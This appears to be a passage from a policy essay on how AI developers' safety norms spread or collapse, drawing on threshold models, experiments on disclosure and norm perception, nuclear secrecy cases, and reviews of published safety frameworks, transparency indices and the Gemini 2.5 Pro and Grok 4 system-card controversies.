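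Unlike people in a square, AI developers often cannot see what the others are doing. Suppose there are five developers and a norm that staff review everything an internal model does to the company's training code. Each developer will comply only if a certain number of the others do, and these thresholds are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. If they all believe that only one other developer complies, the two with thresholds of 0 and 1 will comply and the other three will not.

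The belief is true for the two compliers, and the three holdouts are off by only one. If practice becomes visible, the developer with threshold 2 sees that two others comply and joins them. The developer with threshold 3 then sees three complying and joins, and the last developer sees four and does the same. All five end up complying, though none has become more concerned about safety. An outsider who saw only the original two complying might have thought that most of the industry opposed the norm.

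Full compliance depends on the exact thresholds. If the developer with threshold 2 had a threshold of 3 instead, the remaining developers would see only two compliers and would not join them. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) revisited Granovetter's model and found that a small amount of randomness in individuals' behavior can make the outcome less sensitive to small differences between groups. In this example, a developer with threshold 3 might start complying for an unrelated reason, such as hiring a cautious head of security. The other developer with threshold 3 would then join, followed by the one with threshold 4.

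### How exposure can bring a norm down

Next suppose that four developers have thresholds of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a fifth secretly breaks the rule whatever the others do. The first four believe that all five comply. Each of them therefore counts four other developers as complying, which meets even the highest threshold, so all four comply.

When a journalist exposes the violator, the other four developers stop complying one by one. The developer with threshold 4 now counts only three other compliers, so it stops first. Each of the remaining three then counts two others, so the developer with threshold 3 stops. The developer with threshold 2 then counts only one other and stops, which leaves the last developer alone, and it stops too.

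If the strictest threshold were 3 instead of 4, nobody would have reacted to the news. The collapse also depends on practice staying visible. If the journalist exposes the violator but practice otherwise remains hidden, the developer with threshold 4 secretly stops complying, and the others continue because they don't know. Likewise, in the earlier example, a one-off audit would bring in only the developer with threshold 2. A leak or special investigation may therefore have modest effects in either direction, while regular reporting could transform or destroy the norm.

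Voluntary disclosure could set off either process. In the pessimistic group, the two compliers could prove their compliance and show the others that there were two of them. One announcement would not be enough, since everyone already believed that someone complied. In the group with the secret violator, the four honest developers might all publish proof of compliance to look good. The others would then infer from the fifth developer's failure to publish that it was breaking the norm, and the norm could collapse.

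These examples are deliberately crude. Real compliance is often partial, and a developer's threshold may change when it learns what others have done.

### Popitz and the uses of ignorance

The German sociologist Heinrich Popitz, in *Über die Präventivwirkung des Nichtwissens* ("On the Preventive Effect of Ignorance", 1968), thought the protective effect of secrecy was general. He wrote that a society that uncovered every deviation would ruin the validity of its norms. Diekmann, Przepiorka and Rauhut, in *„The Preventive Effect of Ignorance“ on the Compliance with Social Norms*, divide his hypothesis into the claims that people underestimate how often others break the rules and that this mistake keeps the rules stable. They give tax evasion, bribery and adultery as examples. They also assume that people overestimate how likely and how severe punishment is, so exposure would correct two errors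 that support compliance.

The effect of exposing violations depends largely on the norm, however. Opp, in *The Beneficial and Unintended Consequences of False Beliefs about Norm Violation*, compares fare dodging on the underground with the sexual abuse of children by clergy, which became a public scandal in 2009 and 2010. In both cases people had believed that violations were rare, and punishment was rare too. Opp expects news of widespread fare dodging to produce more of it. He argues that the news about abuse strengthened the norm and led to more punishment, because the harm was serious and the norm against it plainly useful. Earlier exposure would have spared some victims.

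Opp's cases are illustrations for a lecture, and he calls for experiments to test his explanation, but the contrast is persuasive. Passengers who read about fare dodging learn mainly that they could save money, whereas people who read about abuse learn how much damage the rule was failing to prevent. The public might react to a concealed AI accident as it does to abuse, by demanding heavier penalties.

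But most of the people who become indignant don't decide whether to comply. A scandal over skipped safety tests could make voters angrier and rival executives more tempted to skip tests themselves. It would strengthen the norm only if the anger led to penalties large enough to outweigh the temptation.

Ignorance can also encourage violations. Inspectors who think almost everyone obeys a rule have less reason to look for violators, so breaking it becomes safer.

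### When to publicise a violation

In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson study a related choice, in which an enforcer knows that another state has secretly broken a rule and must decide whether to publish the evidence or help conceal it. They argue that publicity can damage the rule in two ways. Under what they call the pessimism mechanism, other states may realise that violations are more common than they had thought, and expect less disgrace if they break the rule themselves. Under the threat mechanism, states endangered by the violation break the rule to defend themselves.

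In their model, an enforcer should publicize a violation if exposure will make the violator comply again, because onlookers will see the rule upheld. It should also publicize the violation if onlookers will comply regardless. It has reason to hide the violation only when the violator won't back down and others would follow the violator's example.

The formal version captures only the threat mechanism. Let b be what an onlooker gains by breaking the rule, d the extra security it gains by matching a violator's weapons, and Ω what it loses by weakening the rule. The onlooker complies if it thinks the other state complies, since Ω > b, and breaks the rule if it knows otherwise, since b + d > Ω. Carnegie and Carson hold Ω constant however many states comply, so only d changes the onlooker's decision. They support their case for pessimism with a verbal argument and archival evidence. The collapse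 of the five-developer norm above shows how pessimism could work without a direct threat.

They tested the theory on 13 secret nuclear programmes after 1967, counting Iraq before and after 1990 separately, and used declassified American documents to find out what officials believed. The United States helped to conceal five, those of Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and Iraq before 1990. It publicised the other eight, at least to other governments or through authorised leaks. All 13 fitted the prediction, though the authors concede that other reasons would have been enough to explain the concealment in Pakistan's case.

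By 1969 American officials had concluded that Israel had a nuclear weapon and that they could not make it give the weapon up. They feared that Arab states would seek Soviet nuclear protection and that countries further away would be less willing to sign the new Non-Proliferation Treaty. Henry Kissinger, then the national security adviser, wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself." American officials also worried about South Korea's programme, but they had a great deal of leverage over South Korea. They warned potential suppliers, leaked information to the press and threatened to withhold aid, and South Korea suspended the programme in December 1976. Brazil was unlikely to yield to pressure, but officials did not expect its neighbours to build weapons in response, so they had little reason to keep its programme quiet.

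This is good evidence that officials took the dangers of publicity seriously, but weaker evidence that they were right, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the US government had announced Israel's arsenal.

Concealment can also do harm, because states that know an enforcer sometimes hides violations can no longer take its silence as reassurance. They may then arm themselves against a programme that does not exist. The enforcer cannot credibly promise to reveal everything, because in the hardest cases it will be tempted to break the promise. Carnegie and Carson suggest that a body with less discretion would help, and that such fears may partly explain why the International Atomic Energy Agency gained stronger powers after 1990.

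An embedded assessor, an outside evaluator who works inside an AI developer with access to its internal systems, could face the same choice. If the assessor hides one developer's violation so that rivals don't copy it, its favourable reports on other developers lose their value too. For most violations, a better approach would be to give the developer a short, fixed time to correct the problem and then publish both the violation and the correction. Rivals would learn that a developer had broken the norm, but also that it had been caught and had to correct the problem.

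### Which assumptions suit AI developers

Publicity tends to strengthen a norm when developers have underestimated one another's compliance, and to weaken it when they have overestimated it. Nobody outside the companies can say with confidence which error is more common among frontier developers, and the answer probably varies by norm. Beliefs about whether a developer publishes a system card are likely to be accurate because everyone can see whether it does, but beliefs about the supervision of internal models could be wrong in either direction.

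Among five developers, each firm is a quarter of what any other firm observes, so a single revelation can have a large effect. Carnegie and Carson similarly note that exposure may do more harm when there are few states and when a norm is young, and both conditions apply to AI. They add that publicizing violations has little effect if everyone already assumes they are common, which may be true of some AI norms.

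Competition triggers the threat mechanism more for some rules than for others. A developer that skips a month of safety tests can launch a month earlier and win customers, so its rivals have a reason to respond even if they don't care what is normal in the industry. A developer that fails to report a near miss gains much less at its rivals' expense. Exposing a violation like this is therefore less likely to start a race, and may well shame the developer into reporting.

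Companies are also easier to bring back into compliance than nuclear states. Regulators can fine them, customers can leave, and a developer can usually run a missed test late or add missing supervision. On Carnegie and Carson's reasoning, this favours publicising violations. The difficult cases are violations that give a lasting lead and that nobody can reverse, such as using a risky training method that is already built into a successful model. Publishing the details of such a method might lead every competitor to adopt it.

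Even in those cases, hiding the violation protects the norm more than it protects the public. While the violation stays secret, the other four developers in the example keep complying, but the fifth is as dangerous as before, and neither regulators nor its customers know to take precautions. Concealment also fails once someone leaks, which is likely in an industry whose staff regularly change employers and talk to journalists.

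Developers could reduce the uncertainty by publishing their thresholds, for example by promising to accept a given standard of internal supervision once three named competitors do. If the five pessimistic developers all made such promises and believed one another, they could reason their way to full compliance without inspecting anyone's systems. The developer with threshold 0 would comply anyway, the developer with threshold 1 would follow, and so on up to threshold 4. Making conditional promises should be much less burdensome than disclosing practice. But a developer could state a low threshold to look cooperative and then fail to comply, so the others would still need a way to check whether it had kept its promise.

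## Experiments on silence, mistaken beliefs and revealed violations

In a laboratory, the researcher knows what each participant is hiding and can measure how wrong everyone else's guesses are. Most participants were students or members of the public playing for small sums. A few studies of film distributors, food makers, company directors and listed companies help show whether people make the same mistakes in business.

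### How people read silence

Unravelling depends on an audience that assumes the worst of a silent firm. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this assumption with a game. A sender sees a secret number from 1 to 5 and can reveal it or stay silent, but cannot lie. A receiver then guesses the number. The receiver earns more when the guess is accurate, and the sender earns more when it is high. In theory, every sender with a number above 1 should reveal it, and a receiver who sees nothing should guess 1.

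Senders revealed high numbers but often withheld low ones, and many receivers guessed too high when a sender stayed silent. Senders predicted the receivers' guesses accurately on average, and how much they withheld depended closely on these predictions. Receivers acted on their beliefs, so their errors came mainly from mistaken beliefs about silent senders.

Receivers needed repeated feedback to become sceptical enough, and people who follow AI developers seldom get it. If a system card leaves out a test, its readers will probably never learn what the result would have been. A leak may correct their view of one developer on one question, but it is a poor substitute for seeing the hidden number round after round, as the receivers did.

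Even experienced audiences can be too trusting. Film distributors sometimes withhold a film from critics until its release, usually because they expect bad reviews. In *To Review or Not to Review?*, Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012) examined 1,303 widely released films and estimated that withholding a film raised its American box office revenue by 20 to 30 per cent compared with similar films. Some filmgoers evidently didn't take the missing reviews as a warning. The estimate depends on how well the researchers matched the films for quality, but it is based on decisions by professionals with millions of dollars at stake.

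Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, studied salad dressings before and after American law required nutrition labels. Before the law, makers of low-fat dressings generally printed the fat content voluntarily, while many makers of fattier dressings did not. The unlabelled dressings differed a good deal from one another. When labels became compulsory, the fattiest dressings lost market share, apparently because shoppers had not worked out from the missing labels which dressings were fattiest.

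A firm can also disclose truthfully and still leave its audience misinformed. In *Complex Disclosure*, a later experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin, senders had to report truthfully but could choose how complicated to make the report. They chose complicated reports more than half the time, and benefited because receivers made systematic mistakes in reading them. The length of a system card is not evidence of candour, though a long one isn't necessarily an attempt to hide anything, since the tests themselves are complicated.

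These findings suggest that AI developers lose less by staying silent than the theory predicts, especially with ordinary customers. Investors, regulators and specialist journalists may be more suspicious, because they can compare developers and ask why one of them has left something out. A standard list of questions would make this easier, because a blank answer is much easier to notice than a missing topic.

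### When approval and conduct point in different directions

Developers might all say in public that nobody should release an untested model, while most of them privately believe that their rivals cut the tests short. *Do the right thing* (Bicchieri and Xiao, 2009) studied a simple version of this conflict with the dictator game, in which one participant decides how to split a sum of money with another, who has no say. Dictators received information that shifted their expectations towards either selfishness or fairness. When what other dictators did conflicted with what those dictators thought people should do, a dictator's expectations about what others did predicted their choice. Expectations about what others approved of had no significant effect after controlling for expectations about what others did.

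Other studies have found a similar pattern. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022), a review of research on social decisions, cites a 1990 field experiment in which people dropped more litter in places that were already littered. The review suggests that people follow the crowd partly because punishment is rare when everyone behaves the same way. In *Examining norms and social expectations surrounding exclusive breastfeeding* (2021), researchers in Mali gave each of four groups of women a different story and asked how likely exclusive breastfeeding was. Expectations about what other mothers did had the stronger influence. The answers were predictions, and the researchers did not observe whether anyone fed a baby differently.

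One exception to this pattern is an experiment on retirement saving, in which people who heard that an expert recommended a savings plan said they would save more than people who heard that most employees contributed to one. Expert advice differs somewhat from peer approval, but it might matter to a developer that is unsure whether a safeguard works. It should carry less weight in most disputes about internal supervision or release dates, which probably have more to do with cost and competition.

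If the results of *Do the Right Thing* hold for companies, published pledges will have little effect on a developer that believes its rivals ignore their own. Evidence that one rival had delayed a launch to finish its tests could influence that developer more than another joint statement on the importance of testing.

Measuring what people really approve of is also hard. In the method that Bicchieri and Xiao pioneered, researchers first ask participants what they consider right, without paying for any particular answer, and then reward others for guessing those answers. In *Measuring Norms*, Aycinena, Bogliacino and Kimbrough (2022) examined the risk that participants give respectable answers in the first step. If they do, the second group is rewarded for predicting what people say rather than what they believe. Anyone who infers the industry's values from executives' interviews runs the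 same risk, and executives have much more to gain from sounding respectable.

People may also ignore information about norms unless somebody shows it to them. *Words or deeds?* (Xiao and Bicchieri, 2012) reports that most dictators looked at information about others when it was free, and were equally likely to choose information about conduct or about approval. But more than 80 per cent would not pay even a very small amount for it. Frontier developers surely try harder to find out what their rivals do, because a rival's launch date or training method can affect their own sales. They have much less commercial reason to investigate whether a rival reviews its near misses properly.

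### Learning that others cheat

Popitz thought that norms survive partly because people don't know how often others break them. Diekmann, Przepiorka and Rauhut tested this idea in *Lifting the veil of ignorance* (2015) with 466 participants, who each threw a die and were paid according to the number they reported. Nobody could punish liars, but the researchers could estimate how much people lied, because each number would appear in about 78 reports if everyone were honest. Participants who learned about others' lying lied more.

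News of a violation can encourage others to break a rule by showing them that violators go unpunished. Here there was no punishment and everyone already knew that, so some people evidently obey a rule only if others do, as Bicchieri's definition of a norm supposes.

Revealing violations can also improve behaviour. In a related dice experiment, *Beliefs about Lying and Spreading of Dishonesty*, Rauhut (2013) first asked participants how many others they thought had lied, then told some of them the true figure. Informed participants lied more than twice as much as uninformed ones if they had underestimated lying, and less than half as much if they had overestimated it. Rauhut did not assign the original beliefs at random, so underestimators and overestimators may have differed in other ways, but both results are what a threshold model like Granovetter's would predict.

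Seeing someone break one norm may also make people less willing to follow another. *Norm Violations and Behavioral Spillovers* examines when this happens, using laboratory experiments and an application to the workplace. If it happens between AI developers, an exposed security lapse at one could weaken others' compliance with testing norms, though companies usually have separate teams and budgets for security and testing.

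There is some evidence that companies imitate one another's violations. *Evidence on Contagion in Earnings Management* (Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal, 2015) studied more than 2,000 cases between 1997 and 2008 in which American companies corrected their published accounts. After a correction was announced, other companies in the same industry or area became more likely to start manipulating their own earnings. The study did not find this spread when regulators or shareholders had taken legal action against the first company, which suggests that violations are more likely to spread when the violator goes unpunished. The study was observational, so hard times in an industry could have pushed several companies towards manipulation at once. But it looked at firms with lawyers and auditors, which makes it more relevant to AI developers than dice-throwing experiments.

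### Pluralistic ignorance and its correction

In pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group privately reject a norm or support a change, but wrongly believe that most others disagree. The term dates from 1931. In a standard example, many white Americans opposed racial segregation more than they thought other white Americans did. People who think they are in the minority keep quiet, and others who privately agree with them take this silence as further evidence of disagreement.

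In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) looked for this mistake among 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh. Husbands in Saudi Arabia typically made the final decision on whether their wives worked. The men attended sessions with others from their area, and 87 per cent privately agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but on average they guessed that only 63 per cent of the others in their session agreed.

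The researchers told a randomly chosen half of the men the true figure. Each man could then take a gift card or sign his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the informed men, 32 per cent chose the service, against 23 per cent of the rest. Three to five months later, about 16 per cent of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, against 6 per cent of the other wives. About 6 per cent of the informed men's wives had been to an interview, against 1 per cent of the others. The difference in employment was small and could have been due to chance. The later figures came from the husbands, some of whom the researchers could not reach again.

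Here, learning what others approved of changed behaviour, which seems to contradict Bicchieri and Xiao's result. A likely reason is that neighbours would notice if a man's wife went out to work, whereas the players in the dictator game were anonymous and had no reputation to protect. If so, developers' stated positions would affect visible conduct, such as whether they publish a system card, more than what they do with models in-house. A developer that wrongly feared ridicule for delaying a launch could gain confidence from learning that its rivals would approve, but it would not learn whether they delay their own launches.

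Senior professionals make this mistake too. Westphal and Bednar (2005) surveyed outside directors of more than 200 American companies for *Pluralistic Ignorance in Corporate Boards*. In poorly performing companies, directors underestimated how many of their colleagues shared their worries about strategy. Where this happened, directors were less likely to voice their worries and companies were less likely to change course. Similarly, several executives at an AI company could easily each think they are the only one who wants to postpone a release. A confidential vote before each major release would at least show them whether they are.

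In *Misperceptions about Others*, Bursztyn and Yang (2022) reviewed many such studies across a range of subjects and found that mistaken beliefs were widespread and that accurate information reduced them on average. People made smaller mistakes about members of their own group. That gives some reason to think developers understand one another better than the public understands them, though beliefs about a rival's secret conduct may be much less accurate than beliefs about a neighbour's opinions.

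But people with accurate beliefs do not always follow the majority. Before a protest march in Hong Kong, Cantoni, Yang, Yuchtman and Zhang (*Protests as Strategic Games*, 2019) told randomly selected university students how many others planned to attend. Students who learned that more people planned to march than they had expected became less likely to march. They seem to have thought they were not needed. Similarly, a developer that learned its rivals were being careful might contribute less to shared safety research or skip a costly precaution. *Nudging with care*, an article on policies that tell people what others do or approve of, also reports several experiments in which such messages backfired.

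A norm against racing to release therefore depends heavily on whether developers see their rivals' restraint as a reason to hold back too or as a chance to get ahead. Nobody has run the equivalent of the Riyadh experiment on the heads of AI companies.

### How large a committed minority must be

A norm can also change because a few people refuse to follow it. Centola, Becker, Brackbill and Baronchelli (2018), in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, recruited 194 people into ten online groups. Members repeatedly met in pairs and suggested a name for a face in a photograph. They earned money if their names matched and lost some if they didn't, and each group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added people who always used the same alternative name.

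These dissenters made up about 15 to 35 per cent of a group. Almost nobody else permanently adopted their name in groups where they were fewer than a quarter, but 72 to 100 per cent of the other members did where dissenters made up at least a quarter. In one case, a single additional dissenter was enough to change the outcome from failure to success.

The researchers' model predicts that the threshold varies, for example with how many past meetings people remember when they choose a name, so 25 per cent is not a law of social change. Choosing a name also involves no conflict of interest, because everyone is equally happy with any name that the whole group uses. By contrast, a developer that adopts stricter testing alone may keep losing customers until its rivals follow.

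In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* by Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021), participants' preferences gradually changed until an old norm harmed them, but anyone who abandoned it early paid a penalty for differing from the others. A threshold model correctly predicted whether a group would abandon the norm in 96 per cent of cases. Many groups kept the norm even when members could choose the size of the penalty, because they set it too high. Most groups abandoned it when the researchers helped everyone understand the benefits of change.

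With five frontier developers, one is 20 per cent of the group and two are 40 per cent, so Centola's threshold falls between them. This doesn't show that two would be enough, because developers differ greatly in size and a market leader's example may count for more than those of two small rivals. The finding may apply better to the developers' thousands of researchers. If a quarter of the staff at every company refused to work on a model whose reasoning they couldn't read, their managers would have to respond, although no experiment has tested how.

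### From individuals to companies

Small stakes are less of a problem than they may appear. *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 experimental studies in which people could lie for money. Participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying, and larger payments made little difference. But all of those payments were far smaller than the value of leading the AI market, and participants risked neither a lawsuit nor their jobs by telling the truth.

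A more serious doubt is that experiments on individuals may overstate how honest a company will be, because its leaders deliberate in private as a group. In *I Lie? We Lie! Why?*, Kocher, Schudy and Spantig (2018) found that people lied considerably more after discussing the choice in a small group than when they decided alone. Group members gave more arguments for lying than for honesty, and the discussion changed their beliefs about the norm. Lawyers and compliance staff may restrain a company from lying, but they may also discourage it from disclosing information.

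Results from one company may also not hold in another. Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014), in *Business Culture and Dishonesty in the Banking Industry*, asked 128 employees of a large bank to report the results of ten coin tosses, with money for each winning toss. The researchers first reminded some of them of their profession, and this group reported winning 58 per cent of the tosses, against 52 per cent for the rest. Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in Banker Culture and Its Influence on Dishonesty*, repeated the test on more than 700 bankers elsewhere and did not find the same effect. Because there are only a few frontier developers, differences in company culture could matter more than any average tendency.

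The experiments also control what each participant knows, whereas AI researchers take their knowledge with them when they change jobs. These moves should correct mistaken beliefs about everyday practices that hundreds of people have seen, such as how strict a rival's internal reviews are. They will do less to correct beliefs about decisions that only a few executives know of, such as why a company overrode a safety team's objection. Confidentiality agreements may keep even former staff from discussing those decisions.

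## What developers' published documents show and leave out

Only the companies' own documents show which standards frontier developers have publicly accepted. Because these documents carry dates and are easy to compare, researchers have counted the safety frameworks, scored the disclosures and graded the companies. These studies mainly measure stated positions. How much they reveal about practice depends largely on how the researchers treat cases where a company has published nothing.

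### How safety frameworks spread

METR proposed safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. They also promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had detailed policies, as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) recorded.

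Four more companies later signed the Seoul commitments, bringing the total to 20. METR's updated comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), lists 12 frameworks published by December 2025, all from signatories. Ten months after the deadline, the other eight signatories had published nothing that METR counted. Those eight included Mistral and the Chinese developer Z.ai, neither of which had a framework by mid-2026.

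The deadline seems to have prompted the companies that took it seriously to publish. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all did so in the weeks around the Paris summit, much as several governments published their views on cyber law just before a UN meeting. Nobody penalised the signatories that missed the deadline. The commitments also let companies withhold details that would increase risk, or whose commercial sensitivity was out of proportion to the public benefit of disclosing them. Each company could judge for itself which details met those conditions.

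### What the frameworks have in common

METR looked for nine elements in the 12 frameworks:

| Element | Frameworks that include it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | none |
| Accountability, such as oversight by a board or third party | 12 | none |
| Provision for updating the policy | 12 | none |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
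| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Tests that bring out a model's full capabilities | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |

Six companies had all nine elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati firm G42. The two rarest elements, halting development and full testing, are also among the most demanding. A company that halts development could lose its place in the market. A developer that tests half-heartedly may never discover that its model has crossed a threshold, and then the rest of the framework doesn't take effect. By contrast, every company reserved the right to change its policy.

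The frameworks also cover different dangers. Most deal with biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that automate AI research. Google DeepMind's added harmful manipulation and misalignment, while Cohere's concentrated on risks such as malware and illegal discrimination. METR noted that xAI and Magic, unlike most of the other developers, relied heavily on benchmark scores to decide when a model was dangerous.

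### Why shared wording is weak evidence of shared practice

Similar wording in developers' documents can come from shared sources. METR has written example frameworks for companies to adapt, the Seoul commitments included a list of topics, and Californian and European rules now call for much of the same content. A dozen companies that fill in the same outline will produce similar documents whether or not they test their models in the same way.

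The developers' thresholds for biological weapons differ in their details. OpenAI's "High" level covered models that give a novice meaningful help beyond what tools available in 2021 could provide. Google DeepMind compared the expected harm with that in a world without generative AI. Anthropic's first threshold covered models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background obtain and use a biological weapon, and it had no comparison year. Microsoft's "High" level covered help for both moderately skilled people who want a known weapon and experts who want a new one. Two developers could therefore run the same tests on equally capable models and reach different conclusions about whether the models had crossed their thresholds.

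By the standard that the Canadian court applied to claims over the seabed, the frameworks establish a fairly general practice of publishing a framework, but not yet a practice of stopping at any particular level of danger. They are good evidence of normative expectations about thresholds, tests and safeguards, but they give a rival much less reason to believe that a developer will follow its own framework when a launch is at stake.

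### Scoring what companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of the index, scores 13 companies' disclosures on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power; 30 cover the model and its release; and 36 cover its use and effects. A company earns credit for an indicator if it discloses enough information to satisfy the definition. If it discloses nothing, it scores zero on that indicator, and the index does not try to infer what the company does in practice.

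The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little reason to seek a high one.

That pattern is hard to reconcile with full unravelling. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose almost everything on the list, which in theory should make its rivals' silence look worse. One likely reason IBM's disclosure had little effect is that the companies have different customers. The three most transparent companies all sell mainly to businesses, which may demand documentation before signing a contract, whereas someone choosing a chatbot probably won't ask how much computing power went into it.

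No company adequately disclosed train-test overlap, the extent to which a model's training data included the questions later used to test it. Without this, a reader can't tell whether a model solved a problem or remembered the answer. IBM was the only company to disclose six other items, so there were at least seven items that none of the other 12 adequately disclosed. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use the models, and the effects of that use. They said more about tests for dangerous capabilities, but often left out details an outsider would need to repeat the tests.

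The average had risen from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 before it fell back, largely because the researchers changed their method. In 2023 they gathered public information themselves, while in 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Some had apparently not disclosed it earlier mainly because nobody had asked. In 2025 Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI did not prepare reports, so the researchers had to search for the information themselves again.

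The fall is also partly an effect of method. The 2025 edition replaced many indicators and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), made several others stricter, so the drop from 58 to 41 overstates how much companies reduced their disclosure. But some did withdraw information. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, while Amazon's fell by two points and Anthropic's by five under the same new criteria.

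### Grading safety from the outside

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more ambitious because it grades how responsibly companies behave. Its July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to whistleblower protection. Staff collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged these grades on a scale where an A is 4.0.

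Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Meta scored 1.32, Z.ai 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud 0.87. xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33) failed. Compared with the December 2025 edition, Meta improved, while OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek declined. No company scored above a D+ for its plans to control AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.

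The Future of Life Institute admits that it has trouble distinguishing companies that do little from those that disclose little. It also has to assume that official statements are true. When the experts considered how the weaker companies treat whistleblowers, some found nothing to evaluate, while others noted that there were no reports of retaliation. Both readings are reasonable, but they would move the grade in opposite directions. A careful but silent company can therefore get a failing grade just as a careless one can, much as the silent developers in the disclosure model all received the same credit.

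Answering the survey is one of the indicators, so a company that doesn't answer slightly lowers its grade. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, although xAI had taken part before. In NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, Mistral said the framework doesn't suit its approach to developing models, which it releases for anyone to download and modify. The institute is also an advocacy organisation, and one indicator records whether a company endorsed a statement against building superintelligence that the institute organised in October 2025. A low grade can therefore partly reflect disagreement with the institute.

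Several findings, however, don't depend on a particular grading philosophy. No company had run human uplift trials, which test whether people with access to a model do better at a dangerous task than people without it, on the flagship models in the index. Almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its external tests related to internal deployment, and it said that outsiders had finished testing only "after some period of broad internal use". This disclosure was useful but unflattering, and it drew a recommendation that OpenAI test earlier. The other eight companies disclosed nothing on this point, so their practice may be better or worse.

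The index also includes cases where a good policy coexisted with poor conduct. Reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which stops a former employee from criticising it. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy, and the institute credits investigative journalists with revealing practices that companies had not disclosed.

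### Auditing promises

A third approach is to check whether companies have kept specific promises. In July 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from AI companies, including promises to test models before release, share information about risks and protect model weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues turned these commitments into a detailed rubric and scored 16 companies on their publicly disclosed behaviour. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was only a little over half.

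Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. A zero means that the company had published no evidence that it protected its weights, not that they were unprotected, and secrecy is easier to justify in security than in any other area. The Future of Life Institute left spending on weight security out of its index because companies so rarely disclose it. Scoring undisclosed protections as zero probably makes companies look worse than they are, while omitting the measure leaves them unassessed on a very important question. An outside assessor who inspected the defences and published only a verdict would serve readers better than either approach.

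The audit is good evidence that companies promised things without arranging for anyone to check them. It can't establish how many promises they broke.

### When a document is missing

A missing document is easier to interpret than a vague one. Anyone can see whether a company has published a system card, so outsiders can enforce a norm of publishing one. Two cases from 2025 show how this works.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card (Google's term for a system card). Google said the release was experimental and documentation would follow when the model became generally available. Journalists and policy researchers objected because anyone could already use the model. About three weeks after the release, Google published a short card, which critics considered thin, and later a fuller report. In August, 60 British parliamentarians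 signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was meeting them.

xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 with no system card at all. Much of the criticism came from staff at rival developers. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the launch "reckless" and a break with the practice of other major developers, though he acknowledged that their practice had faults too. Boaz Barak of OpenAI said he had hesitated to comment on a competitor but considered xAI's handling of safety irresponsible. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. It had simply not published the results. xAI released a card about six weeks after the launch.

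These episodes seem to be much stronger evidence of a social norm than the existence of 12 frameworks is. Critics appealed to what other developers did and to what all of them had promised. Neither company argued that silence was acceptable, and both eventually published without being fined or sued. But the norm was weak, because a card published weeks late can't help anyone decide whether to use the model at launch.

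Google's explanation also shows how a company can accept a norm but dispute when it applies. In Bicchieri's definition, a rule applies to a type of situation, and Google in effect argued that an experimental release was a different type. OpenAI made a similar argument in April 2025, when it released GPT-4.1 without a system card because, it said, the model was not a frontier model. Critics can contest such labels when a model is released publicly, but they have no chance to do so when a company uses it only internally.

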